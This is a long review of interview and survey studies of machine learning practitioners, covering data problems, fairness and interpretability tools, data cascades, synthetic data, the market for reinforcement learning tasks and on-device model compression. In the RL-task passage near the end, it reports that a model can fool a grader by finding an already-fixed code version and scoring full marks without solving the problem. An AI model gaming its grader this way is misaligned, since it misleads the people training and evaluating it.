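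When teams put the model into the product, software engineers complained that data scientists wrote poor code. Seventeen of the 45 participants raised code quality. Data scientists resented having to do engineering, and one struggled to persuade a team leader to hire an engineer. The two groups sometimes misunderstood each other's terms. For example, "performance" often means accuracy to a data scientist but speed to many software engineers. At one organisation, poor documentation meant that when people left, the team lost their knowledge and even the model.

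Of the 45 participants, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and only nine mainly on software engineering. The researchers interviewed few managers, no dedicated data specialists and no clients, so they heard about the data mostly from the people who received it. The owners of the spreadsheet and the warehouse might have said that the requests were vague, and the interviews contain some evidence of this. Data scientists who hired outside firms to collect or label data often gave unclear instructions, and labelling firms working from the same specification disagreed widely.

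Like Microsoft's employees, these practitioners struggled most with data. But Microsoft had internal tools for the whole workflow, a twice-yearly conference on machine learning and mailing lists with thousands of members, while smaller organisations often improvised. Only 11 of the 28 collected any data on how their products behaved in use.

### Fifty studies together

By 2022, so many researchers had asked practitioners about their problems that Nahar led a second study to combine the results. For *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took search terms from 21 papers they already knew and found 341 candidates from 2010 to 2022. They read these and kept 39, then added 11 from the reference lists of those papers. Of the final 50 papers, 30 used interviews, 11 used surveys and nine used both. The 43 papers that gave numbers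 of participants included a total of 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses.

The team copied out 520 passages in which the papers reported a problem, sorted them into groups over many rounds of discussion, and counted how many papers mentioned each group. Poor tools and technical support for developing models came up in 19 of the 50 papers, as did the difficulty of testing a model when nobody has specified exactly what it should do. Three more problems appeared in 17 papers each: unrealistic expectations among people who know little about AI, goals too vague to turn into a measurable target, and poor data. Conflicts over code quality appeared in only three papers.

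These counts do not show how common a problem is among practitioners. Nahar and colleagues counted each paper once, so the 17 participants who raised code quality in the earlier interview study add only one paper to its total. They also left out problems that data scientists face alone, such as hyperparameter tuning, so their total of 4,758 practitioners is not evidence about the gap Mojica-Hanke's team looked for between what practitioners say and what they do. And 31 of the 50 papers set out to find problems. Such papers rarely report that a problem was absent, so Nahar's team concluded that it could not assume a problem was absent because a paper did not mention it.

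### What recurrence proves

Practitioners in China, in small European firms and at Microsoft all complain about data, so the complaint is clearly not peculiar to Microsoft. Hearing the same complaint in several places is weaker evidence of how serious the problem is, or of whether machine learning causes it. Nahar and colleagues say that many of the problems on their list are familiar from ordinary software. Of the studies described here, only Wan's had a comparison group to separate machine learning problems from those of software in general.

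The 50 papers are also not fully independent of one another. They include the studies by Amershi's team and Wan's team as well as Nahar's own interviews. If the meta-summary counted participants as those papers report them, these three studies supply 966 of its 4,758 participants, or about a fifth. The set also includes a 2018 survey of data scientists at Microsoft by Kim, Zimmermann, DeLine and Begel, the last three of whom also worked on the 2019 Microsoft study. According to the meta-summary, some people may have taken part in more than one study.

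Researchers also drew on one another's work. Nahar's team prepared its interview guide by marking passages in 15 earlier papers and condensing them into nine areas to ask about. When participants described keeping the details of a dataset in their heads, the team labelled this "tribal knowledge" and cited the Microsoft paper, which had used the same phrase. The participants' experience was real, but the earlier work made the team more likely to notice it and give it the same label. The meta-summary suggests that research on these problems is approaching saturation. But if each team takes its questions from earlier studies, interviews may seem to add nothing new because nobody asks about anything else.

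Findings are stronger evidence when the researchers did not suggest them. In Microsoft's questionnaire, the open question about challenges came before the list of nine stages, so the stages cannot have prompted the answers about data. Wan's team did not use the nine stages, and took its list of topics from a standard guide to software engineering and from research on job design.

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries in early 2022. Their seven stages correspond closely to Microsoft's nine, with cleaning, labelling and feature engineering merged into one. Respondents rated understanding the problem, rather than data, as both the most important and the most complex stage. At Microsoft, by contrast, the nearest category, specification, ranked between fifth and eighth. The two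 surveys differ in too many ways to say why. Kalinowski's team asked for ratings and Microsoft's for descriptions, and 55% of Kalinowski's respondents worked in companies with fewer than 2,000 employees. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the order of problems at Microsoft holds everywhere.

The closest thing to a recent replication is *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners at one semiconductor company, where a product can take weeks or months to make, so training examples are scarce. They identified 16 problems, of which unclear roles were the most critical. The company has no central machine learning team and assigns people to projects as needed, so data scientists often do everything from extracting data to developing the model. Some practitioners keep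 private notes, and in some projects the training data is the model's only specification. The researchers conclude that the known problems recur but take a different form when the work depends on physical manufacturing. They had read the earlier studies closely and compare their results with Nahar's interviews at length, so they confirmed the earlier findings already knowing what to look for. The study also relies on new interviews and does not repeat the Microsoft survey.

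The stages may be changing faster than the list of problems, because a ready-made language model can replace training, as it did in some of the newer articles that Mojica-Hanke's team read. The spam filter team could now ask such a model to sort each message, without choosing features or training anything. The team would still need correctly labelled messages to check whether the filter worked.

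## Fairness and interpretability: what product teams needed and research had not supplied

A spam filter that makes few mistakes overall may still block far more genuine mail from one group of people than from another, perhaps because its training messages contained little of the first group's dialect. Fairness researchers study such differences. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compares what commercial product teams said they needed to make their systems fairer with what researchers were publishing.

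Researchers at the time mainly offered metrics that measure how differently a model treats groups of people, for example by comparing its error rates for women and men. They also offered algorithms that reduce such differences by changing the training procedure or adjusting a trained model's answers. Researchers usually took the data as given.

Holstein's team interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, working on products such as image captioning, web search, chatbots and tutoring software. The researchers first interviewed six product managers for half an hour each. The other 29 interviews were longer and covered each stage of a team's work, with questions about specific episodes, such as a time the team had discovered a fairness problem. The researchers then asked interviewees to imagine returning to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question,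 so that they would not limit themselves to needs they thought somebody could already meet. For each question put to the oracle, the researchers asked how the team currently tried to answer it. They later surveyed 267 practitioners, using answer options drawn from the interviews.

The team recruited partly by finding news stories about biased products and writing to the people who had built them. It acknowledged that this may have attracted unusually motivated participants, so the obstacles they described arise even when people care about fairness.

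### Where the methods did not fit

Most interviewees said their teams tried to improve fairness by changing the training data rather than the model. In the survey, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said the team had collected more data, the most common remedy. That is about 40 people, because only 21% of respondents belonged to such teams. An algorithm that takes the data as given was little help to teams that needed different data. For example, one interviewee, an engineer working on automated essay scoring, needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the team's data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from without paying people to score every essay. Interviewees disagreed about the cost of new data, and one developer of image captioning software called collecting it a last resort. Collecting data from scratch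 also causes new problems.

Fairness metrics generally require a team to know who belongs to which group. To measure how often a spam filter blocks genuine mail from women, for example, a team must know which genuine messages women sent. Many teams had no such information about individuals. Companies whose products are used in American schools, for instance, are usually not allowed to collect it. Demographic data for a whole school is a poor substitute because, as one interviewee pointed out, the only pupils using the product may be those in the gifted or remedial classes. Several teams tried to use such coarse data but soon gave up for lack of time.

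A data scientist in automated hiring described a tool that estimated people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided against using it because it was "buggy". Errors in such estimates can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose that a model makes errors for 10% of one group and 30% of another, that the groups are the same size, and that the estimator puts one person in five in the wrong group, whether or not the model was right about them. The measured error rates would be 14% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) and 26% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10), a gap of 12 points instead of the real 20.

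Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. A software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". About half of the survey respondents (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams found serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. Those studies could be small. One chatbot researcher got eight or ten participants at a time, too few to represent everybody, even when recruiters tried to make the group diverse.

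Few teams had a process for finding fairness problems in advance, although they did look for security risks that way. Some met and tried to imagine everything that could go wrong, but what they thought of depended on who attended. Of the roughly 70 respondents asked, 23% (about 16 people) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% (about 14) that it ran automated tests. Interviewees who searched the research literature for metrics often found none that suited their product. Many published metrics concerned the allocation of something scarce, such as jobs or loans, whereas a search engine or captioning system more often does harm by repeating a demeaning stereotype.

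### From a complaint to a repair

After one image-captioning team released its product in many countries, customers complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. The team could not easily fix this by adding more pictures of those stars, because nobody on it knew what all of them looked like. One developer knew what Beyoncé looked like, but said that if a Taiwanese celebrity had too few images, "I actually don't know what they look like to go and fix that".

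A team that can find the right pictures must then decide how many it needs. This team's product manager described the method as hope plus trial and error, guided by the developers' experience with similar models. The developer said that the first estimate was often wrong, and that it could take two weeks to find out. Even a change that improved the metrics could make the product worse for some users in ways the team had not expected.

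Holstein and colleagues do not report how the celebrity problem ended, but they describe how the same team fixed another one. The captioner often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses. This time the team found the error itself, because it had discussed possible biases beforehand and designed its test images to reveal them. It traced the cause to imbalances in the training data, then replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" in the captions with "healthcare professional".

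This fix stopped the stereotype from reaching users and needed no fairness metric or algorithm to adjust the model. But it made the captions less informative for everyone and did not correct the imbalance in the data. Other teams also made local fixes, such as blocking certain outputs, and some found that the blocking was unfair to particular groups of users.

### Explaining a model to colleagues

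Interpretability means making a model's behaviour understandable. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. Researchers had mostly treated interpretability as a matter between one person and one model, and considered an explanation good if it let the person predict what the model would do. The interviewees wanted that too, but they also used explanations to win over colleagues, and many put this first.

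A data scientist who had spent nearly a decade modeling customers at large companies described winning the trust of internal auditors, lawyers and the staff who check that lending is fair. The team gave them plots and other information to pass on to their superiors, which gradually earned it more freedom in choosing models and less monitoring. At another bank, data scientists worked with the compliance staff before building anything, and wrote a document explaining each feature the model would use and why it posed no legal risk. This made it easier for the staff to trust the finished model.

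Different colleagues wanted different explanations. Bank representatives wanted to know why the model had refused a loan so they could tell the customer and find out how to turn the refusal into an approval. Doctors told one data scientist that they always looked at five things, so a ranking of 200 features was useless to them. One head of machine learning, whose model used students' grades and law-school test results, built in a rule that a higher score could never count against anyone. The team could promise users this without explaining the rest of the model.

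Many interviewees had tried inspecting models with LIME and SHAP, which weight each input by how much it contributed to a single decision, but they were generally uneasy about both. One found that LIME gave very different answers from run to run, and that SHAP was consistent but not necessarily good enough. Builders also tested the model on unusual cases, compared it with earlier versions, and listed the features that mattered most. One consultant said the strongest features were usually unsurprising, and the fifth or sixth were more likely to reveal something new.

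An explanation can reassure colleagues without being accurate. A few interviewees implied that including one, regardless of its content, could comfort people because it suggested diligence. Hong and colleagues cite research in which data scientists misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. Because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, most of what the study reports about auditors' trust comes from people trying to earn it. Auditors might have described explanations that failed to convince them.

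Holstein's interviewees also struggled to convince colleagues that a fault was serious. A manager of a translation product wanted a tool that could turn one complaint into a hundred examples of the same fault, because that would make it much easier to persuade enough people in the company.

### After the toolkits spread

Technology companies meanwhile packaged the researchers' metrics into free software, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Before 2022, studies consistently found that practitioners knew little about the toolkits. Since 2023, many participants have reported using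 them and adapting them to their own work. Fairness testing once depended on individual enthusiasts, and in one study it began with conversations at the water cooler. Later studies describe established company procedures, staff whose job is fairness, and checks on the training data at the planning stage.

This is good evidence that some companies have changed, but weaker evidence about companies in general, because most of the studies questioned different people in different years. The review describes one exception, in which Vaast interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and 2023. Regardless of their own experience with AI ethics work, they felt that AI ethics was being treated as more important. All nine reviewers had written studies of the kind they were reviewing, and three had worked on the Holstein study.

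*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 software practitioners who had worked on projects across 23 countries. Their techniques for promoting fairness varied widely between projects, and they did not check the results consistently. Model performance, deadlines and missing features often took priority over fairness. Some practitioners at first confused fairness with accuracy, but an overall accuracy score cannot show whether a system fails one group more than another.

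The two studies' findings probably differ because the researchers interviewed different kinds of people. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 fairness specialists, many of whom had built dedicated testing procedures at their companies, as one would expect of specialists. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed people in varied roles, who may be closer to the ordinary practitioner, though a sample of 26 cannot show how common such procedures are.

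Having a toolkit does not ensure that a team can interpret its results. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every metric a toolkit offered without understanding which were appropriate, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Suppose a loan model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in two groups of 100 people each. If 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would repay, the model approves 50 people in the first group and 32 in the second. It therefore meets a fairness metric that requires equal error rates but fails one that requires equal approval rates.

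| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model is perfectly fair under equalised odds, which compares the first two rows. It favours group A under demographic parity, which compares the share of applicants approved. It also fails predictive parity, which compares the last row, because its approvals are much less reliable in group B. As long as the groups repay at different rates, no adjustment can make an imperfect model pass all three tests. A team that runs them all can therefore usually find one that makes its model look fair, and choosing the right one requires a judgement about lending that the software cannot make.

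The toolkits also address only part of what Holstein's interviewees had asked for. They mostly examine a finished model's answers, and Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still lack tools for earlier stages, such as labelling data fairly or exploring it before training. Researchers had made their existing methods easier to use, but those methods don't help a team decide which schools to collect essays from.

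The organisational obstacles have changed least. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In the Holstein survey, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none at all. Specialists now exist, but product teams often set their schedules and budgets, and some of those Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed said short deadlines limited them to superficial checks. Startups have even less time and money for this work. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the gap between the intended and actual use of fairness tools partly to organisational factors. Practitioners told several research teams that managers listened more readily when a law or a paying customer required the work.

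Much of this work also goes unrecorded. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed, 2024) draws on interviews with 22 technical practitioners, 14 of them in the Global South. The practitioners improvised ways to cope with imperfect conditions and turn broad values into technical choices, but did not document them systematically, so their colleagues and successors have to work them out again.

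### Whether teams would use what they asked for

Holstein's team reported ratings for 14 kinds of support, from help with designing test sets to ethical case studies, and between 52% and 71% of those asked called each one very or extremely useful. Because the ratings are so similar, they give researchers little idea of what to build first. Nobody asked the respondents what they would give up to get a tool, and they may have exaggerated their concern for fairness because they felt they ought to have it. Considered alongside the 21% whose teams gave fairness a high priority, the ratings seem to show goodwill toward the tools more than demand for them.

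For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who check whether language models demean or ignore social groups. The participants said they cared whether a published test gave consistent results, but most did not consider this when deciding whether to use one.

The same study also shows why low use of tests does not prove that practitioners don't need them. Harvey and colleagues distinguish tests that are not useful from useful ones that practitioners still don't use, a difference that download counts would not show. For example, one participant found that a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection was not useful because many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Other participants thought a test might help but could not send customers' data to an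 outside tool, or had no time to search for existing tests and made their own. One company wanted about 30 cases that its system must never fail, and it was unclear how to get these from a benchmark of thousands.

The better reply to the objection is that some of Holstein's interviewees had already worked on the problem. One team had built its own estimator of sex and ethnicity, and others had tried regional data before giving up. That effort is stronger evidence of a need than a rating on a five-point scale. The accounts were still self-reported, but they described specific past events. They are good evidence that the obstacles were real, but much weaker evidence that teams would adopt any particular solution.

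Researchers can test that only by giving a team the tool and seeing what happens. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, three observed and questioned people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Nineteen proposed tools for a particular use, field or stage of development, and researchers designed many of these with their intended users. For example, ten practitioners helped design Farsight, which prompts people to consider possible harms while they prototype a product that uses a language model. Practitioners have praised some of these tools, but praise from people who helped make them is again only a stated preference.

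Deng and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop listing known problems and start testing fixes inside companies. That seems right for ordinary predictive models, because another 20 interviews would probably produce the same complaints about time and priority. The case for more interviews is stronger for generative AI, which few of the 161 studies cover. For instance, it is not yet clear who should check for bias when one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and only the second has data about the product's users.

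## Data work and failures that surface late

When a product team learns of a fault from a customer complaint, the cause may be data collected years earlier. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) named this pattern a data cascade in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They define it as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which build up technical debt over time. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later.

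The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 53 practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Twenty-three worked in India or on Indian projects, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa, ten of them in Nigeria. The participants applied machine learning to problems such as cancer diagnosis, landslides, lending and wildlife protection, where mistakes can harm people or animals. Twenty-eight worked at startups, 16 at large companies and nine at universities, and 45 were men. The team recruited through developer groups, personal contacts and snowball sampling. Because of the pandemic, it could not watch anyone at work, so it knew of the failures only from what participants said.

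### From a clean photograph to a missed disease

In one of the team's examples, developers trained models to detect eye disease in photographs. They used clean images to get a high score, and in use the models missed the disease when there were small specks of dust on the image. The researchers do not follow a single clinic through the whole sequence, but other remarks in the interviews describe most of the steps.

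Developers collect photographs in-house, or send a specification to the people who take them, so the lens is clean and the lighting good. They train the model on most of the photographs and test it on the rest, which are just as clean, so the score is high and the model goes out to clinics. One practitioner in India said that errors appear if nobody services the equipment every 12 months. Dust settles on the lens, the model misses the disease, and the patient goes home untreated. A practitioner in West Africa said of such a mistake, "you leave this person to go blind".

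Teams rarely notice a problem like a dusty lens because they watch a score for the whole system, such as its accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model catches 95% of diseased eyes in clean photographs but 50% in dusty ones, and that one photograph in ten is dusty. It would catch 90.5% of diseased eyes overall (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50). This drop has many possible explanations, and developers looking only at the overall figure would have no reason to suspect the lens. They would see the drop only if a doctor examined the patients again and sent back the right diagnoses.

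A score also measures only how well a model fits its dataset, which may misrepresent the world. A practitioner in India described a model that predicted where poachers would strike. After its release, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong, and the developers then learned that their data left out most of the poaching attacks. The patrols were already short of resources, so concentrating them in some areas could have moved the poaching to others.

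Faults that start in the physical world take the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appear after release. The interviews suggest that the delay occurs because conditions keep changing. Wind shifts a camera, or new banking regulations change what lenders can record, and a model that worked at release stops working. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) instead attributes the delay to noise in real surroundings, such as dust, shadows and pen marks, but noise that was there from the start would do its damage on the first day.

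### Four triggers, counted in people

Of the 53 participants, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one data cascade and 24 (45.3%) two or more. Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the causes into four triggers and gave the share of participants who reported each, overall and by region.

| Trigger | All 53 | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data, or changes | 29 (54.7%) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
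| Developers know too little about the field they are working in | 23 (43.4%) | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| The people who collect the data have other priorities or rewards | 17 (32.1%) | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Organisations do not document data for one another | 11 (20.8%) | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The physical trigger came up most often, which is unsurprising because about three quarters of the participants relied on cameras, sensors or other hardware to capture data. Participants described clouds and new houses that caused errors in a landslide detector, and a drop of oil on an image that a model could mistake for cancer. A few developers put noisy images into the training data on purpose. One said this lowers the dataset's quality but makes the model better at ignoring bad images.

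Developers may have to decide what counts as a right answer in a field where they lack expertise. One participant was training a model on an insurer's past claims decisions and estimated that 10% to 15% of them were wrong. The model would learn these errors, and nobody could go back and correct them.

Many projects depended on nurses, farmers or patrollers who collected data on top of their usual jobs, often without adequate pay. The founder of a health startup in India described a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality and had stopped trying. In another Indian project, doctors disliked running a test for as long as the developers needed, and 25% to 30% of the recordings were too short to use. In a few cases, field workers invented data. Paying more did not always help, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one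 kind.

One American robotics project lost four months of medical data because of poor documentation, after collaborators changed the layout of the records without understanding the context. An American aquaculture team working in a remote Nordic ocean had planned its record-keeping in advance, and later used even a note of the time of a lunch break to diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

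The 16 American participants reported 18 triggers, the 23 Indian participants 35, and the 14 African participants 27. The researchers' account suggests that Indian and African participants reported more because most of them had to collect their own data with the help of local partners, which gave more opportunities for misunderstandings and conflicting interests. Americans mostly started from existing satellite, sensor or public data. They reported the physical trigger most often, probably because many of their projects concerned ecology and climate. The regional differences may therefore partly reflect the kind of project rather than the country, and the numbers are small.

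### What the 92% counts

The 92% is a share of participants, not of projects or models. The researchers read each transcript and counted anyone who reported "a trigger, impact, or signal of data challenges". This is looser than their own definition, which requires a chain of events that compounds over time. Someone who complained of a badly documented dataset could apparently have been counted without describing any later problem.

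Two members of the team read the transcripts independently, but the team did not measure how often its coders agreed. It argued that codes were part of its process and not a product. Many qualitative researchers would accept this argument for themes, which are interpretations. The argument is weaker for a percentage, which is a product. Another pair of readers might have put the figure at 80%. Even if the coders had agreed perfectly, the percentage would still be uncertain because the sample was only 53 people.

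The interviewers also asked every participant about data quality and its later effects. Participants had typically built such systems for four or five years, and most people with that much experience could recall one bad experience with data in a 75-minute interview. The paper does not make clear what period the answers cover. In one place it reports that 45.3% of participants experienced two or more cascades "in a given project", but elsewhere it gives the figure without that limit.

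According to the researchers, practitioners were completely unaware of the most severe data cascades until they surfaced. A participant whose model had been in use for six months could not report a failure that would appear in its third year. The interviews therefore probably overcount minor data trouble and undercount the slow failures that make the concept important. The figure is good evidence that people in such projects commonly experience data trouble, but it does not show how many projects that trouble ruins.

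The team also concluded that cascades are often avoidable. Participants with the fewest cascades ran their models frequently, worked closely with experts in the field, kept clear records and checked incoming data. However, these participants may also have had more money, more time and easier access to experts, all of which the researchers list as conditions for avoiding cascades.

### Whether incentives explain the neglect

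The paper's title quotes a practitioner in Indian healthcare, whose remark points to a difference in rewards. A new model can earn its builder publications, citations and a job, while an improved dataset is hard to show to anyone. People with a deadline therefore work on the model and accept the data mostly as it comes. Flaws in the data surface much later, and sometimes someone else discovers them. The difference in rewards would also explain why technical papers describe data work so briefly, since researchers write about what brings credit.

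Interviews provide limited evidence about motives. The remark "Everyone wants to do the model work" describes other people. Participants are good witnesses to what their employers and conferences reward. They are less reliable on why they themselves skimped on data, because blaming the system is more comfortable than admitting carelessness. The interviewers also brought up incentives with every participant, which partly explains why the subject is so prominent in the results.

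The argument about publications also fits this sample awkwardly. Only nine of the 53 participants worked at universities, and 17 were startup founders, who presumably need paying clients more than citations. Participants reported that clients expected "magic" and would not pay for good data, and that some developers tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. These incentives need a different remedy from the one Sambasivan and colleagues propose, which is for conferences to give more room to work on data. That would do little for a founder whose client wants a demonstration quickly.

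Some of the neglect came from a lack of training or feedback rather than a lack of rewards. A computer science lecturer in the United States said that people in the discipline never learn to collect data, and other interviewees had trained on tidy practice datasets. Participants in one Indian health project said that their field partners became more careful after getting immediate feedback on the quality of the data they were entering, and did not mention extra pay.

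The strongest evidence that incentives matter is the story of the health worker on a fixed salary who collected good data, saw no reward, and stopped. The researchers heard even this story second-hand, from the founder.

### Know-how that data workers can and cannot describe

Data work may be skilled even when it is neglected. For *Unlocking the Tacit Knowledge of Data Work in Machine Learning* (2023), a short paper on work in progress, researchers asked 19 practitioners what tacit knowledge they use to build datasets, and why. They arrived at three themes: what makes data good depends on the situation, the people who do the work are inseparable from the data, and building data requires understanding the model that will learn from it.

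Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, describe what are probably the same 19 interviews at greater length. The researchers, who worked at the South Korean company Upstage, spoke in Korean to people from 13 organisations. Each participant chose an application, such as reading credit cards or finding defects in mobile phones, and filled in a worksheet with the steps of building a dataset for it while thinking aloud. Their advice included the following:

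- Mark text in a scanned document with boxes instead of centre points. Boxes cost more to draw, but anyone who later needs the centre can calculate it from the corners.
- Build a small trial dataset first, and label some examples yourself, to find the awkward cases before you write the final instructions.
- Have several people write the labelling instructions, so that they do not reflect one person's bias.
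- Show new labellers a video of somebody working through examples. One participant found that labellers then direct their attention in the same order, and even report similar odd cases.
- Look at examples where the model disagrees with the label, because the label is sometimes wrong.

Somebody has now written down all of this know-how, but other remarks show only where experience matters. One participant said that people who have been through a lot of training runs have "gut feelings" about what will go wrong. The same person once spent a day looking at images one by one before deciding which to use for training and which for testing. The aim was a test set that closely represented the cases the model would be judged on, but knowing that aim isn't enough to choose the images. Another participant had some sense of when a new batch of data would help the model, but could not make it more concrete.

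The researchers asked participants directly which parts of the work required tacit knowledge. Collins had warned against this kind of question, and the answers support the warning. To learn what guided the choice of test images, an interviewer would have needed to sit beside the participant for part of that day and ask about particular pictures.

The study's design also contributed to the theme that people are inseparable from data. Participants had to choose a task in which people would label unstructured data, such as images or speech, because the researchers preferred tasks that involve more human work. Someone who builds datasets from automatic records, such as clicks on a website, might have described a more mechanical job.

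### Data work for large language models

Developers of large language models work with far more text than anyone could read. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked on this data, for half an hour each. All ten considered data quality their biggest challenge, but they disagreed on what quality meant, and all of them judged it by looking through examples in a spreadsheet. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle."

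Participants stressed that this was only their own habit and supposed that colleagues used something more sophisticated, but all ten did the same. Such an admission is more credible than a claim to follow good practice, because it does not make the speaker look good. People who built models said they did not look at the training data unless the model's output surprised them, and assumed the data team had fixed everything. Cascades begin this way, although participants did not report one.

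In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) found the same reliance on checking data by eye in newer work with synthetic data, meaning data that one model generates to train or test another. They held 29 interviews in the United States between May and August 2024, 19 with practitioners and ten with specialists in responsible AI. Kapania also worked on the data cascades study, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence. The researchers had difficulty recruiting because companies compete fiercely over data.

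Practitioners said they used synthetic data to save time and money. Dozens of teams at one organisation tested their models every week, too often for people to score all the answers. Another practitioner said that a security expert might need up to 45 minutes to produce one example of an attack on a model, while a program could generate one for far less money.

The practitioners usually checked results by "eyeballing" or "spot-checking" them. This catches obvious faults that affect a whole dataset, but can easily miss a few bad entries. One practitioner asked a model to generate test prompts that reflected a range of social and cultural identities. Every response was about tacos, because a single example that mentioned Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. The practitioner noticed this by reading the output. Another asked a model for synonyms to vary a set of test prompts. For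 "red", it returned other colours but also words associated with blood. The practitioner thought political or racist associations might have got in too, and added, "we currently don't know".

Few practitioners checked data by any means other than reading it. Some trained a model with a small batch of synthetic data and measured the effect, and a few asked doctors or other experts to review examples. One team used the generating model's own confidence to judge its outputs, and recognised that this was circular. Using one model to score another raises a similar problem, because a model may give higher scores to answers like its own. Several participants did not at first think of such scores as data, so an interviewer who asked only about "data" would have missed them.

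Practitioners neglected data work mostly because they were rushed. One said that people did not want to validate the data now "because of the urgency associated with everything". Another said that several attempts to document synthetic data better had failed because work moved too fast. Many of the people Sambasivan's team interviewed in 2020 also described pressure to move fast.

Newer interviews cover language models only in passing. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in nine organisations. The researchers deliberately weighted the sample towards self-driving vehicles and similar systems, then added a few people who worked on foundation models, the large general models that include language models. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) concerns practitioners in the European Union who handle personal data or build systems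 that the law treats as high-risk. It argues that existing methods for checking data mostly serve a model's performance and stability, and that data protection law gives little guidance on how to meet its requirements in a particular project.

The market for training tasks is a better test of the incentive argument because companies now pay a great deal for data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people who build or use such tasks, nine in calls and nine in writing. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered spending more than $1 billion on such tasks in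 a year.

Buyers also have a financial reason to want good tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing on each task, so a faulty task can waste more money than the buyer saved by choosing a cheap one. A common fault is a grader that the model can fool. In a programming task, for example, the model may find a later version of the code that already contains the repair and get full marks without solving the problem. The high score can then hide the fault in the task, much as testing on clean photographs hides a model's poor performance on dusty ones. People in the trade said that preventing this takes many rounds of checking.

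Even so, founders of companies that build these tasks called quality the main obstacle to growth, and a researcher at a smaller AI company described motivating contractors and checking their work as "the grunt work". Sambasivan's team had used the same phrase in 2021 for how the field saw data. The founders have an interest in stressing how hard quality is, since they sell it, but the researcher was speaking as a customer. If data were neglected only because working on it went unrewarded, this much money should have reduced the neglect. The money has certainly increased the supply of data, but it is harder to tell from these answers whether it has changed the standing of the contractors who check the data, because they were not interviewed.

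## How Apple engineers shrink models to fit on a phone

Even a model trained on good data may be too big or too slow for the device meant to run it, or may drain the battery. Between March and July 2022, Hohman and colleagues interviewed, for 45 minutes to an hour each, 30 Apple specialists who worked on this problem. Thirteen were compression experts who develop techniques and advise other teams, 11 built models for products, and six built internal tools. On average, the 30 had spent 4.1 years making models efficient, more often for images and video than for text.

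Companies shrink models to fit on a phone because a model that runs there keeps the user's photographs and speech off their servers, works without a connection, and can process live video without waiting for a reply. Much of the participants' advice is about things other people can measure, such as how few bits a model's numbers can take before its answers get worse. It can therefore be checked against experiments published since 2022, which is hard to do with remarks about colleagues or incentives.

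### Fewer bits, fewer weights or a smaller copy

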